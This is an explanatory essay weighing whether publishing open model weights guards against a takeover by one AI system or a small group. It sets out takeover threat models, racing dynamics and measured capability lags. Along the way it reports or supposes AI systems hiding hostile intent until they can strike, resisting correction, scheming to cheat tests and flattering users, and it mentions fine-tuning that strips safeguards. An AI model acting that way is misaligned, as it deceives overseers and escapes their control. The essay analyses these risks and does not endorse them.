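# Publishing AI model weights to prevent a takeover by one system

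## What open weights are and why they might prevent a takeover

Open weights are the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers have commercial and scientific reasons for publishing them, and some people argue that publication could also prevent a takeover. If one AI system, or the people who own it, got far enough ahead of everyone else, it might take lasting control of the world. Supporters argue that publishing the most capable models would keep others close enough behind to resist. Opponents answer that publication mainly adds AI agents that nobody controls. Much of the dispute depends on facts about what a downloaded model is, what its new holder can do with it, and what only the developer has.

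### What a download contains

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that compute a response by passing text, images or other data through a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the responses. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has, for most purposes, the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

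A usable release needs slightly more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the network processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone with all of this can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next piece of text, while a chat user sees only the finished reply, after processing steps the company keeps hidden.

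The downloader can run the model on their own or rented machines, without an account and without anyone watching. They can also inspect its parameters directly, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes is necessary for some research into how models work inside and is not possible through a company's interface. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing. A hospital might do this to improve its medical notes. Others do it to remove the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of published text models are variants fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Filters that run outside the model are even easier to defeat,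 because the downloader can leave them switched off. The downloader can also copy the model, compress it so that it needs less computing power, connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent, and share the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

Open weights usually come without the training data, the training code or computing power. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot repeat the training or fully check what went into it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run open models themselves, reports the criticism that even the most open releases fail to democratise research and development, because that work still requires data-centre-scale computing. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI,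 add that even serving or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Small open models run on ordinary devices, but the largest, though free to everyone, are useful mainly to organisations that can pay for the machines to run them.

### Open source, paid access and the one-way door

People often call open-weight models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Bengio and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models as falling short of this definition, because Meta published the weights and the code for running them but did not release the training code, and attached restrictive licence conditions. The difference matters less for the question of takeover than it does for science. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model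 as open or not by whether its weights are available, and treats everything else as a matter of degree.

A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request to those computers and receives an answer. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit how much they use it, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. It can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded.

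Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a correction and ask people to adopt it. A hosting site can delete its copy, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can post it again. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot undo a release.

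Any protection a release offers against a takeover depends on the leader being unable to take the copies back. Access that a company can revoke does not protect anyone against that company, or against a system that has seized control of its computers. For most other purposes, this irreversibility is rightly counted as a drawback.

### Takeover and the advantage behind it

Takeover means that an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains lasting control over humanity against its will. Bengio and colleagues define a related idea, the "loss of control scenario", in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The two ideas overlap, but either can happen without the other. If no one could stop a group of runaway programs, but the programs didn't rule anyone, that would be a loss of control but not a takeover. A dictator who used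 a perfectly obedient AI to rule humanity would have taken over without any loss of control over the AI.

A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is the usual explanation of why an AI might attempt a takeover by itself, though the dictator's case shows that a takeover does not require it. To take over, a misaligned system or a bad owner would also need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A misaligned system no stronger than other systems can do harm, perhaps a great deal of it, but the others may be able to stop it.

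The holder of such an advantage could establish a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), by the philosopher who popularized the term, defines a singleton as any order with a single coordinated agency at the highest level, and many people could shape it together. It need not be a tyranny, since a world federation that people had freely chosen would qualify. Preventing a singleton is therefore a different goal from preventing a takeover, and a policy might help prevent a singleton while doing little to prevent a takeover.

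### The hedge as Musk and Altman put it

Publication first became prominent as a hedge against takeover in December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and explained it to the journalist Steven Levy. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) reproduces the central exchange. Musk described a choice between a small number of AIs and many, and thought that many was probably good. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone and not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He said that everyone, not just Google, would be able to use whatever OpenAI built. OpenAI's later account of its early years quotes a similar message about the small but real chance of being a counterweight to Google.

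Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humanity restrains its worst members because most people are good and their collective force is greater. Similarly, he thought it much likelier that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor than that one AI would become far more powerful than everything else. He feared a single dominant system that went wrong, or fell into the wrong hands, with nothing to counteract it.

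The analogy depends on two facts about people: most of them are decent, and no one person is much stronger than the rest. The conclusion applies to AI systems only if both are also true of them, and neither is automatically true. Bostrom made the second condition explicit when he restated the idea a few months later. The systems would have comparable capabilities, and different people in different countries would have built them for different purposes. If the controls on one system failed, the others, presumably still under human control, would constrain it. He thought this was a poor argument for openness, and Alexander had already objected that openness would give the technology to the least careful developer.

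Musk and Altman were talking about open-source research and code, whereas the proposal now is to publish model weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay also by Alexander, recalls that critics at the time expected advanced AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. Training turned out to need vast computing power. A person who downloads a model today can use it but cannot build the next generation from it. Publication is therefore less dangerous than the critics of 2015 feared, but it also does less to equalise power than its advocates hoped.

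OpenAI published the weights of no new large language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025, but others continued to argue for open weights. More than a hundred companies signed an open letter in favour of them in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that supporters reason much as Altman did, that bad people will get open models regardless and good people can use them in defence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open models with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, and warns that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) raises the concern of an American market controlled by a few closed providers. These concerns are reasonable, but most are about market share, regulation and dependence on a few suppliers,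 and a reader could accept them all and still doubt that a published model would stop an AI system from seizing control.

### The argument as five claims

Stated in full, the case for publication as a hedge against takeover needs all of the following.

1. One system far ahead of all others could take over.
2. Publishing weights shrinks that lead.
3. Those who download the model can run it at a scale that matters.
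4. They would use it to resist, and their copies would not share the leader's faults.
5. The danger from copies that nobody controls is smaller than the danger that the release removes.

If the first claim is false, there is no takeover risk for open weights to reduce. The claim might be false because a lead in capability does not bring control over armies, factories and governments, or because no developer will ever be far enough ahead to gain that control.

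A release shares only the published model, as it stood on the day of publication, so the second claim is less certain than it looks. The leader may have a better model that it has not released. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, even if the public has not heard of it. The lead that matters for takeover is the gap between the best frontier model and the best model everyone else can use. Bostrom also noted that if developers had equal access to algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data.

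The third claim is also about computing power. Many running copies of a model might be able to resist a takeover if they had electricity, chips and competent people behind them, but a file sitting on a disk could not. Download counts like the one for gpt-oss-120b measure how often people fetched the file, not how many people run it or on what hardware.

The fourth claim requires downloaders to use their copies for defence, when most of them wanted the model for something else. The copies would also have to be sound where the leader's system is not, and Bostrom warned that AIs built from one template might all contain the same flaw in their controls. This is in tension with the second claim, because publishing the leader's own best model shrinks the lead most but also produces copies that begin with exactly the leader's faults. A weaker model from an independent developer would be more reliable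 for checking the leader's system but less able to counter it. The problem is smaller if the threat is human, since a sound system controlled by a would-be dictator has no hidden fault for the copies to inherit.

The fifth claim compares the protection that open weights offer with the danger from uncontrolled agents, which are AI systems acting in the world that no person or organisation can reliably direct or stop. Both need to be measured in the same way. Bengio and colleagues write that the usual approach to such a danger is to estimate marginal risk, the amount a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that a series of increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Protection should also be measured by how much a release adds. If several models of similar ability are already public, one more adds little danger and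 little protection.

A release counts as a hedge only if all five claims hold for it. This is a demanding standard even if each claim seems plausible. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, but the same multiplication applies to any others.

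Publishing a model may be a good idea for reasons unrelated to preventing a takeover. Brookings argues that open models can cost less over the long run than paying a closed provider, and that they keep working when a network connection fails. A clinic or a law firm can run one on its own premises without sending confidential documents to another company. Casper and colleagues mention that publishing DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. These benefits may well justify a release that fails as a hedge against takeover, particularly if the model is too weak to be dangerous. But they cannot replace any of the five claims, because a model can be cheap, private and useful to researchers without making a takeover harder.

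## Which takeovers a release could prevent and which it could hasten

Anyone who proposes a release as a hedge has to say which takeover they want to prevent, because the five claims are stronger against some takeovers than others. Most of the takeovers people fear are of four kinds. A misaligned AI might seize control from inside the leading developer. A few people might use the leader's AI to seize power for themselves. A state with the strongest AI might dominate every other state. Finally, many AI systems might together push humans aside, with no single winner. A release might help prevent the first three, which depend on one party's lead, though it can also hasten some of them. It does almost nothing to prevent the fourth.

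### Four kinds of takeover

Suppose the leading developer has trained a misaligned system, has not noticed the fault, and runs the system on more computing power than any outsider has. The fourth of the five claims, that people elsewhere would use their copies to resist and that the copies would not share the faults of the leader's system, is the weakest in this case. The copies closest to that system in ability are likely to be the least independent of it. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten essay of August 2026, also expects a hostile superintelligence to avoid alerting its victims until it can strike suddenly. The defenders would therefore have to be running their copies, and looking in the right place, before there was anything obvious to see.

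A release could also help earlier, by letting outsiders find the fault in a dangerous system. Bostrom suggests that developers fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback, and that outside researchers might correct this. But those researchers would need to examine a model closely related to the dangerous system, whereas resisting a takeover calls for models as different from it as possible.

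When the danger is a few people with an obedient AI, shared faults matter less. But it is doubtful that publication would shrink the lead, because the plotters may be the people who decide what to publish. Company leaders who meant to seize power would keep their best model to themselves, and might publish one they had secretly trained to favour them. Protection has to come from another developer, or from a release the company made before anyone in charge had such plans.

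Alexander argued in 2015 that people worried too much about a takeover by a few people. He expected a government to step in if it saw a company becoming even a quarter as powerful as itself. A company could succeed only by defeating the army before anyone reacted, and he thought that if AI can advance that fast, publishing it is far too dangerous anyway. He added that the United States once had the only nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. But that is a single case, and a bomb cannot replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a dictator needs, as AI might. His argument about government also assumes that the government is not part of the plot. If the few people are a head of state and some senior officials, they command the institutions that ought to stop them.

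He also ranked rule by a bad person with a controllable AI as far better than extinction. Someone who accepts that ranking can still want protection from such a ruler. The two dangers also overlap. People who seized power with AI would have to let it do the work of police, soldiers and clerks, and would have few humans left to check it. If the AI had a hidden misalignment that had done no harm until then, it would have its best opportunity to do harm.

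If a state attempts the takeover, the most doubtful claim in the case for publishing weights is that people who download them could run their copies at a scale that matters, because a state can commandeer data centres and use an army alongside its AI. Bostrom expected that once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power would decide who is ahead, so influence over the future would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He saw this as an attraction for anyone who would rather trust existing governments and publics than whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough, but it would not reassure a small country that fears a large neighbour.

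States can download models too, so the effect of a release depends largely on which state is ahead. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025), a forum post that faults such scenarios for ignoring open models, warns that North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model but could combine an open one with their existing military and hacking expertise. The hedge is meant to level power in this way, but whether that is welcome depends on the country. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the open-weights letter of July 2026 by stressing the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States has, while denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights. A release by the leading American developer could hasten that kind of takeover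 by helping such a government catch up, whereas a release by companies in the authoritarian state would give away some of that state's own advantage.

Humans could also lose control to many systems, none of which ever has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that systems of similar ability run businesses, armies and ministries for different owners, and every owner who keeps humans in charge loses ground to those who do not. Humans could then lose control step by step. The hedge's first claim fails here, because the danger does not come from one system far ahead, and shrinking a lead does not reduce it. Publication may make it worse by putting capable systems in more hands. Bostrom observes that competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. He also suggests that attack could become easy while defence does not, for instance if anyone could engineer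 a destructive microorganism. In a world of many independent powers, one of them would eventually release it. He therefore thought that making a singleton less likely, which supporters of openness count as a benefit, might prove catastrophic.

He did describe a version that could go well, in which AIs with different goals compete for human customers and investors much as companies do. That version needs a state strong enough to enforce the law on all of them. He compared the situation without such a state to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and the human populations as small principalities hoping to join the winning side.

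### The careless developer

The early critics of openness worried mainly about a takeover by a misaligned system, and they argued that publication would make one more likely. Alexander illustrated this with a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope is that the best researchers will understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download the design without needing those researchers and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. Publication would therefore let the least careful developer determine how soon the AI is switched on.

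Alexander granted that openness would help if AI progressed slowly and people could easily control it. There would then be many roughly equal systems, people could adjust them until they cooperated, and nobody could gain too much power by owning the only one. He doubted both conditions. By his account, evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons, so a small further step in intelligence might have enormous effects. An AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within a month, which he and others call a hard takeoff. Giving everyone a copy would then be useless, because people would lose control of every AI almost as soon as the first useful one appeared. He also doubted that control would be easy, because programs do what programmers wrote, not what they meant, and a system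 more powerful than its makers might resist correction.

Eleven years later, Alexander's objection is somewhat weaker on speed but mostly holds on control. Progress has been very fast, but it has taken years rather than a month, and several companies have reached similar levels. Control has not proved easy. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

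The story also depends on Dr. Good being ahead. A careful leader loses some of their lead by publishing, but if the leader is careless, publication may give more careful people a better model to study. Alexander partly conceded this in the same essay. He had heard that various Dr. Amorals were already rushing ahead, and he guessed that OpenAI might be an act of desperation by people who could not otherwise keep up with them.

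OpenAI's founders read the essay after a correspondent sent Musk a link to it on 2 January 2016. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-founders, replied within the hour. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public largely through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Sutskever restated the objection that, if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he wanted to keep sharing for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

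The email came three weeks after the company had launched with openness as its public answer to the danger of a single dominant AI. It shows that two of the founders never expected to publish their most powerful systems, though not that the objection is correct. Sutskever mentioned hardware before the company recognised how much it would matter. In February he was still writing that large clusters of machines mattered less than key ideas, and according to OpenAI (2024), the company realised in early 2017 that advanced AI would need vast amounts of computing power.

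### How openness tightens the race

In a 2017 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom made a more general argument that does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Openness makes a monopoly less likely because it removes some of the differences that let one developer get far ahead. For the same reason, it leaves developers closer together in the last stage of the race. A leader with close rivals would lose its place if it paused for safety work, some of which may be possible only when the system is nearly finished, or if it accepted a safety measure that made its system, say, a hundred times slower. As more developers come near the front, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

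*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) applies this to DeepMind and OpenAI. While DeepMind was well ahead, it could have taken the time to check its work before doing something really dangerous. Once OpenAI became a credible rival, DeepMind became more dangerous, however careful it was. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each can persuade itself that hurrying is responsible.

Openness can also help a small group win outright. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a given idea, and a team of *n* has a probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). Since all *k* ideas are necessary, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration,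 that *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members. Then *p* is about 0.095, *q* is about 0.63, and the ratio is about 6.6. With three ideas still to find, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If somebody publishes two of the three, it is less than seven times as likely. This makes the contest fairer, but the winner may be a handful of people who represent nobody. Publishing weights probably has a weaker effect than publishing ideas, because a release usually leaves out the training code and data, and with them many of the ideas.

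Bostrom also thought openness might ease competition, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. This works only if rivals believe that the leader will go on sharing, and one release is weak evidence of that. On balance, he thought losing the option to slow down probably mattered more than any uncertain benefit from having many AIs, at least for someone who wants to minimise the risk of permanent catastrophe. He found a close race easier to defend for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since they might gain a great deal from getting advanced AI sooner.

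### A twelve-month lead, before and after publication

Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, both improve their models at the same speed, and the leader plans to pause for six months of safety work. Without publication, the leader is still six months ahead when it finishes that work.

Now suppose that a release cuts the lead to three months. The rival draws level halfway through the six months of safety work, and by the end the leader is three months behind. A leader that refuses to lose its place has to stop after three months, with half the work undone. Working on safety and capability at the same time does not help. If the leader splits its effort equally, each month it loses half a month of lead and completes half a month of safety work, so it still finishes only three months of safety work before the rival catches up.

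How much this matters depends on the rival. One that would do the same six months of safety work adds little danger by catching up. The release also takes the same nine months from careful engineers as from anyone inside the leading company who hopes to seize power. Such a person would have sole control of the strongest AI for three months instead of 12.

In the usual argument for the hedge, the fifth claim compares the danger that a release removes only with the danger from copies that nobody controls. The example shows that a release could also make the leader's own system less safe, even if every downloader behaved perfectly. Anyone weighing the release has to count that danger too.

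The leader's margin depends on its nearest rival, whether that rival is open or closed. If another closed laboratory is already three months behind, bringing open models up to the same level leaves the leader with as much time for safety work as it had before. Publishing weights therefore reduces that time most, and does most to counter a monopoly, when the leader is far ahead of everyone. When several developers are close together, it has little effect on either.

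### What laboratory employees asked for in July 2026

In the example, a leader with time to spare spends it on safety. Many people who work at the leading companies doubt that any company could do so alone. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

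Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the full text of the letter. The signatories write that frontier AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They want to be able to slow down later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. The letter does not mention open weights.

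The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people are worried about speed, and weaker evidence of what the laboratories' staff think as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed a need to slow down. OpenAI had also signed the letter in favour of open weights, as Willison notes, so its leaders apparently see no conflict between the letter and the statement.

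Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he signed, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. This closely resembles Alexander's careless developer, except that the leading American companies keep their best weights closed, which shows that developers can race without publishing them. If none of them has time to spare now, another release cannot leave them with much less.

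Publishing weights could still make an agreement to slow AI development harder to reach, because the agreement has to include every developer that could carry on without the others, and publication might create more of them. Whether it does depends on how much a downloader can advance AI development by starting from someone else's weights.

### Computing power and six months of warning

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responds to his own earlier view. He argues that people who download a model lack the computing power to become frontier developers. He adds that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open one for several years, which leaves time to prepare for whatever the open model might do. He now describes himself as neutral on open weights.

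The need for computing power rules out any Dr. Amoral who has no data centre, because a downloader who cannot train a successor stays at the level of the published model. In the example above, the leader could then stop for six months and still be three months ahead of the downloaders afterwards. But Sutskever was worried about someone who already has overwhelming hardware. A rival company or a government in that position can fine-tune the model, use its outputs to train another, and put it to work on research. The cost of computing power therefore reduces the number of people to worry about, but leaves those best placed to attempt a takeover.

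Downloaders can also sometimes improve a model. One commenter on *It Is Untenable* cites DeepScaleR, a small model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of fine-tuning, though it remained awful at everything else. The same commenter recalls that when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, others copied the method within months, sometimes for less than $5,000. The commenter feared that one good paper might show how to turn an existing open model into something much more powerful. DeepScaleR shows that downloaders can cheaply catch up in one skill, but it gives little reason to think they could take the lead in general. Catching up could still be dangerous in a skill like hacking.

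The six months of warning depend on the closed systems being aligned, a condition Alexander states himself. Aligned systems could warn people about a dangerous open model and help them prepare, and he expects defenders to have the advantage after that. But he also writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. A misaligned leading system would have no reason to give an honest warning, and neither would people using an obedient one to seize power. His argument makes a release look fairly safe when the leading AI and its owners are both trustworthy, which is when hardly anyone needs a hedge against them.

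A six-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. If automated research tripled the speed of progress, six months would bring as much progress as 18 months do now. In the discussion below *It Is Untenable*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with several others, argued that a model one year behind would be irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He argued that by the time someone published the equivalent of last year's best model, far stronger systems would be in use throughout the economy and the military. Those systems would probably find any terrorist group that used the open model to build a bioweapon, and could limit the damage if they failed to find it.

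The post questioned Kokotajlo's claim, asking why a rogue AI that was terrifying in 2027 would not even deserve a mention in 2028. According to the post, other researchers had made the same claim, apparently without a serious attempt to defend it with theory or data. Kokotajlo replied that it followed from the speed of progress in his scenario, but admitted that he was not confident.

If Kokotajlo is right, open models will be too far behind the leader's AI to threaten or restrain it. If progress is slower, they will keep some of their danger and some of their protective value. Supporters of a release cannot argue both that a long lag makes it safe and that the copies will restrain the leader, unless the lag is long enough for defenders to prepare and short enough for the copies to resist. Neither Alexander nor Kokotajlo gives evidence that a six-month lag meets both conditions.

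## How much of the leader's advantage publication removes

Publishing a model's weights can shrink the leader's advantage only if it gives someone a better model than they already had and they have enough computing power to use it. The first condition depends on who publishes the weights and what is already public. Both conditions can be roughly measured to estimate how far publication can narrow the lead and where it stops helping.

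### Who publishes

Suppose the leader's nearest rival is four months behind, and everyone else relies on the best open-weight model, which is ten months behind. If the leader publishes its best model, the rival and everyone else can use it the same day. If the leader publishes a model from six months ago, the rival gains nothing, because it already has a better one. If the rival publishes its own best model, everyone else moves up to the rival's level, but the leader is still four months ahead.

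| Who publishes what | Nearest rival is behind by | Everyone else is behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 4 months | 10 months |
| The leader publishes its best model | 0 months | 0 months |
| The leader publishes a model from six months ago | 4 months | 6 months |
| The rival publishes its best model | 4 months | 4 months |

In the earlier example, the leader was 12 months ahead and a release cut its lead to three months. Only the leader could have made that release, because nobody else had a good enough model. A release by a follower cannot shorten the leader's lead over its best rival.

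A follower's release can still help prevent a takeover, because it gives many more people a model of the follower's quality. If the leader bought or hacked its one serious rival, or a government took charge of both companies, public copies of the rival's model would still exist.

Nearly all recent open-weight releases have come from developers behind the leaders. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists ten key releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine came from Chinese companies whose models trailed the best closed ones, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The tenth was gpt-oss from OpenAI, a leading developer that sold access to stronger models without publishing them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one general index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla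 campaigns for open technology, so it has no obvious reason to understate what open models can do.

A company with the best model can charge for it, while a company with the fourth best may gain more from the attention and customers that a free release attracts. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It counts about four substantial providers of closed models and far more of open ones. Publication would bring the world level with the leader only if a company released a model as good as the leader's, which companies have had little reason to do.

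### Two measurements of the lag

When a follower publishes its model, the useful measure is how far that model trails the leader's in the skills that matter for a takeover. Hacking is probably one of those skills, both for a system trying to seize control and for people trying to stop it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the gap in hacking ability in two ways.

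The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security background, and the hardest eight called for an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI then matched each open model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

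For the second, AISI had models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. From the two results together, AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

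AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Other measurements roughly agree. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for GLM-5.3 in October. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

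In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each major open release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the weights became public. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind.

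The lag grew by 29 days in 29 days because no better open model appeared. The lag is therefore shortest on the day an open model is released. If the best open model is two months behind at release and nobody improves on it for four months, the lag grows from two months to six and averages four. A takeover could happen at any time between releases, so the average lag is a better guide to how far behind the defenders' models would be.

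Raschka's comparison also includes a release that did not change the lag. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, when it was 175 days behind. Ergo scored 323 on the index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 337. On this measure, Ergo gave no new ability to people who were willing to use the Chinese model. It did help organisations that avoid Chinese models, such as an American agency with rules against Chinese software. Those organisations have a lag of about six months, compared with about three for everyone else. Anyone judging a proposed release can check in a few minutes whether it beats the best model its intended users could already run.

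### What the leader has not released

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public could use or at least knew about. But laboratories finish their models before selling them, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model three months behind the public product is six months behind what the company's staff are using.

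A model can exist for months without being generally available, as Claude Mythos Preview did. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to defend software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 had a similarly strong ability to build complete attacks on software. A method like Raschka's, which counts only publicly available models, would measure the lead from a date later than April. Anthropic told the public that its model existed, but another company might not.

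Companies that publish weights have unreleased models too, and Moonshot AI may already be running its next one internally. The delays before release partly cancel out when measuring one laboratory's lead over another, but not when measuring its lead over downloaders, who cannot use anyone's unreleased model.

Public tests can also make open models look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the nine whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that questions on the internet end up in training data, so a model can do well on them without being able to do much else. The post does not cover the latest models, but if the pattern still holds, a three-month lag on a public index could be five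 months or more in practice.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A leader that speeds up achieves more in six months, so its advantage can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The best evidence that this may be happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, so six months now bring about as much progress on those tasks as 12 months did then.

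The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, gives a central figure of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

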